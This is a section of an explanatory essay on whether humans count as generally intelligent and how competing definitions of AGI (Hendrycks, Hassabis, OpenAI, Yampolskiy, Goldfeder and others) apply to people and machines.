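### Must humans count as general?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that there is no precise measure of generality. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that it "admits of degrees". Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play draughts. Variants of AlphaGo, a later program built for the board game Go, could also play chess and Atari video games, so their methods were more general, but they couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

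Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't quantify generality, because there is no mature theory of it. They suggest looking at what sort of learning makes one mind more general than another. Someone who has memorised the way from home to three shops may find those shops quickly, but someone who has learned the map can also find a new address or avoid traffic. On their view, "general" is a matter of degree, like "tall", so we can compare two minds without first deciding exactly how broad a mind has to be to count as general.

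Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, rely on an example instead of a scale. They treat humans as a paradigm case of general intelligence, an example so clear that any sensible use of the term has to include it. A pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, even though it is far better at arithmetic than people. Since humans are general and make mistakes, general intelligence can't require perfection. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that the researchers don't think it requires universality either. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

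This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary speakers are wrong to call humans general. If someone defined "tall" as at least three metres and said nobody had ever been tall, we would conclude they had changed the meaning of the word. But a standard example can turn out to be a mistake. People once thought whales were obvious examples of fish, and changed their minds after learning more about both. LeCun could say that calling humans general is a similar mistake, but he lacks a theory of generality as good as the biology that led people to reclassify whales.

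The philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues accept that the opposite view is coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Their argument therefore can't refute people who hold that view. It supports the conditional conclusion that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do current language models.

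Goldfeder and colleagues argue that defining generality by human abilities is circular. Their objection applies to the definition that Chen and colleagues start from, which is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Daniel Story finds it puzzling that Chen and colleagues use this definition and then accuse some of their critics of a bias towards humans.

A circular definition can still be useful. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. Checking whether the bar was a metre long would have taught nobody anything, but people could use it to measure other things. Similarly, we can use human abilities to measure how broad an AI is, but not to show that humans can handle a large share of all possible problems. A defender would need to show that to answer the argument from the body under its strict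 first premise.

Humans also vary, which makes them a less fixed standard than a metal bar. *The Relativity of AGI* objects that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so a machine might have it in one sense and lack it in another.

Yampolskiy imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A visitor asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to remember a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people would fail too. Yampolskiy argues that a machine could match humans perfectly, including their weaknesses, and still be far from general.

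### What each choice means for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), like the word "general", has several meanings. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an AGI would match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that they based this on a psychological theory of how human abilities are related. Demis Hassabis describes AGI as able to do almost any cognitive task that humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Yampolskiy requires an AGI to be able to learn anything that another agent can learn.

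It is revealing to ask whether people would meet these definitions themselves:

| What an AGI must do | Would one well-educated adult qualify? | Would humanity as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult (Hendrycks) | Yes | Yes |
| Do almost any cognitive task humans can (Hassabis) | No | Yes |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No, since it can't outperform itself |
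| Learn anything another agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | No | No |

An individual person would meet only the first definition. No one can do almost everything that surgeons, translators, composers and physicists can do collectively. A machine that fell short of Hassabis's standard might therefore still have broader abilities than any living person.

Some researchers avoid a single threshold. Meredith Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by how well they perform compared with people, but they divide breadth into only two levels, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a criticism of this two-level division by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality. A system at the top level can do the full range of human cognitive tasks in every domain, a standard no individual person would meet.

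Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to abandon the term, argue that a useful goal must be possible, consistent and measurable. In their view, success at everything computable is impossible, a standard based on humans is inconsistent, and OpenAI's definition is not measurable because evaluators would have to keep testing systems on an ever-growing list of jobs. They say the wording matters because a misleading name for a whole field's goal could lead researchers to copy humans when machines could do more.

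Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to surpass people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Dropping the word "general" still leaves the problem of choosing and weighting tasks, because one system might learn languages faster while another learns chemistry faster. They leave it to others to decide how useful a task is.

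The choice of definition also affects predictions about what happens after AGI. Researchers have long debated how quickly AI would progress from AGI to superintelligence, which far exceeds human abilities. Yampolskiy says there would be no interval, because an AGI by his definition is already superintelligent. An AGI by Hendrycks's definition might only match a well-educated adult, and could take days or decades to surpass everyone. Yampolskiy's definition moves this period to before AGI without shortening it, since machines would still have to progress from human-level intelligence to something much broader.
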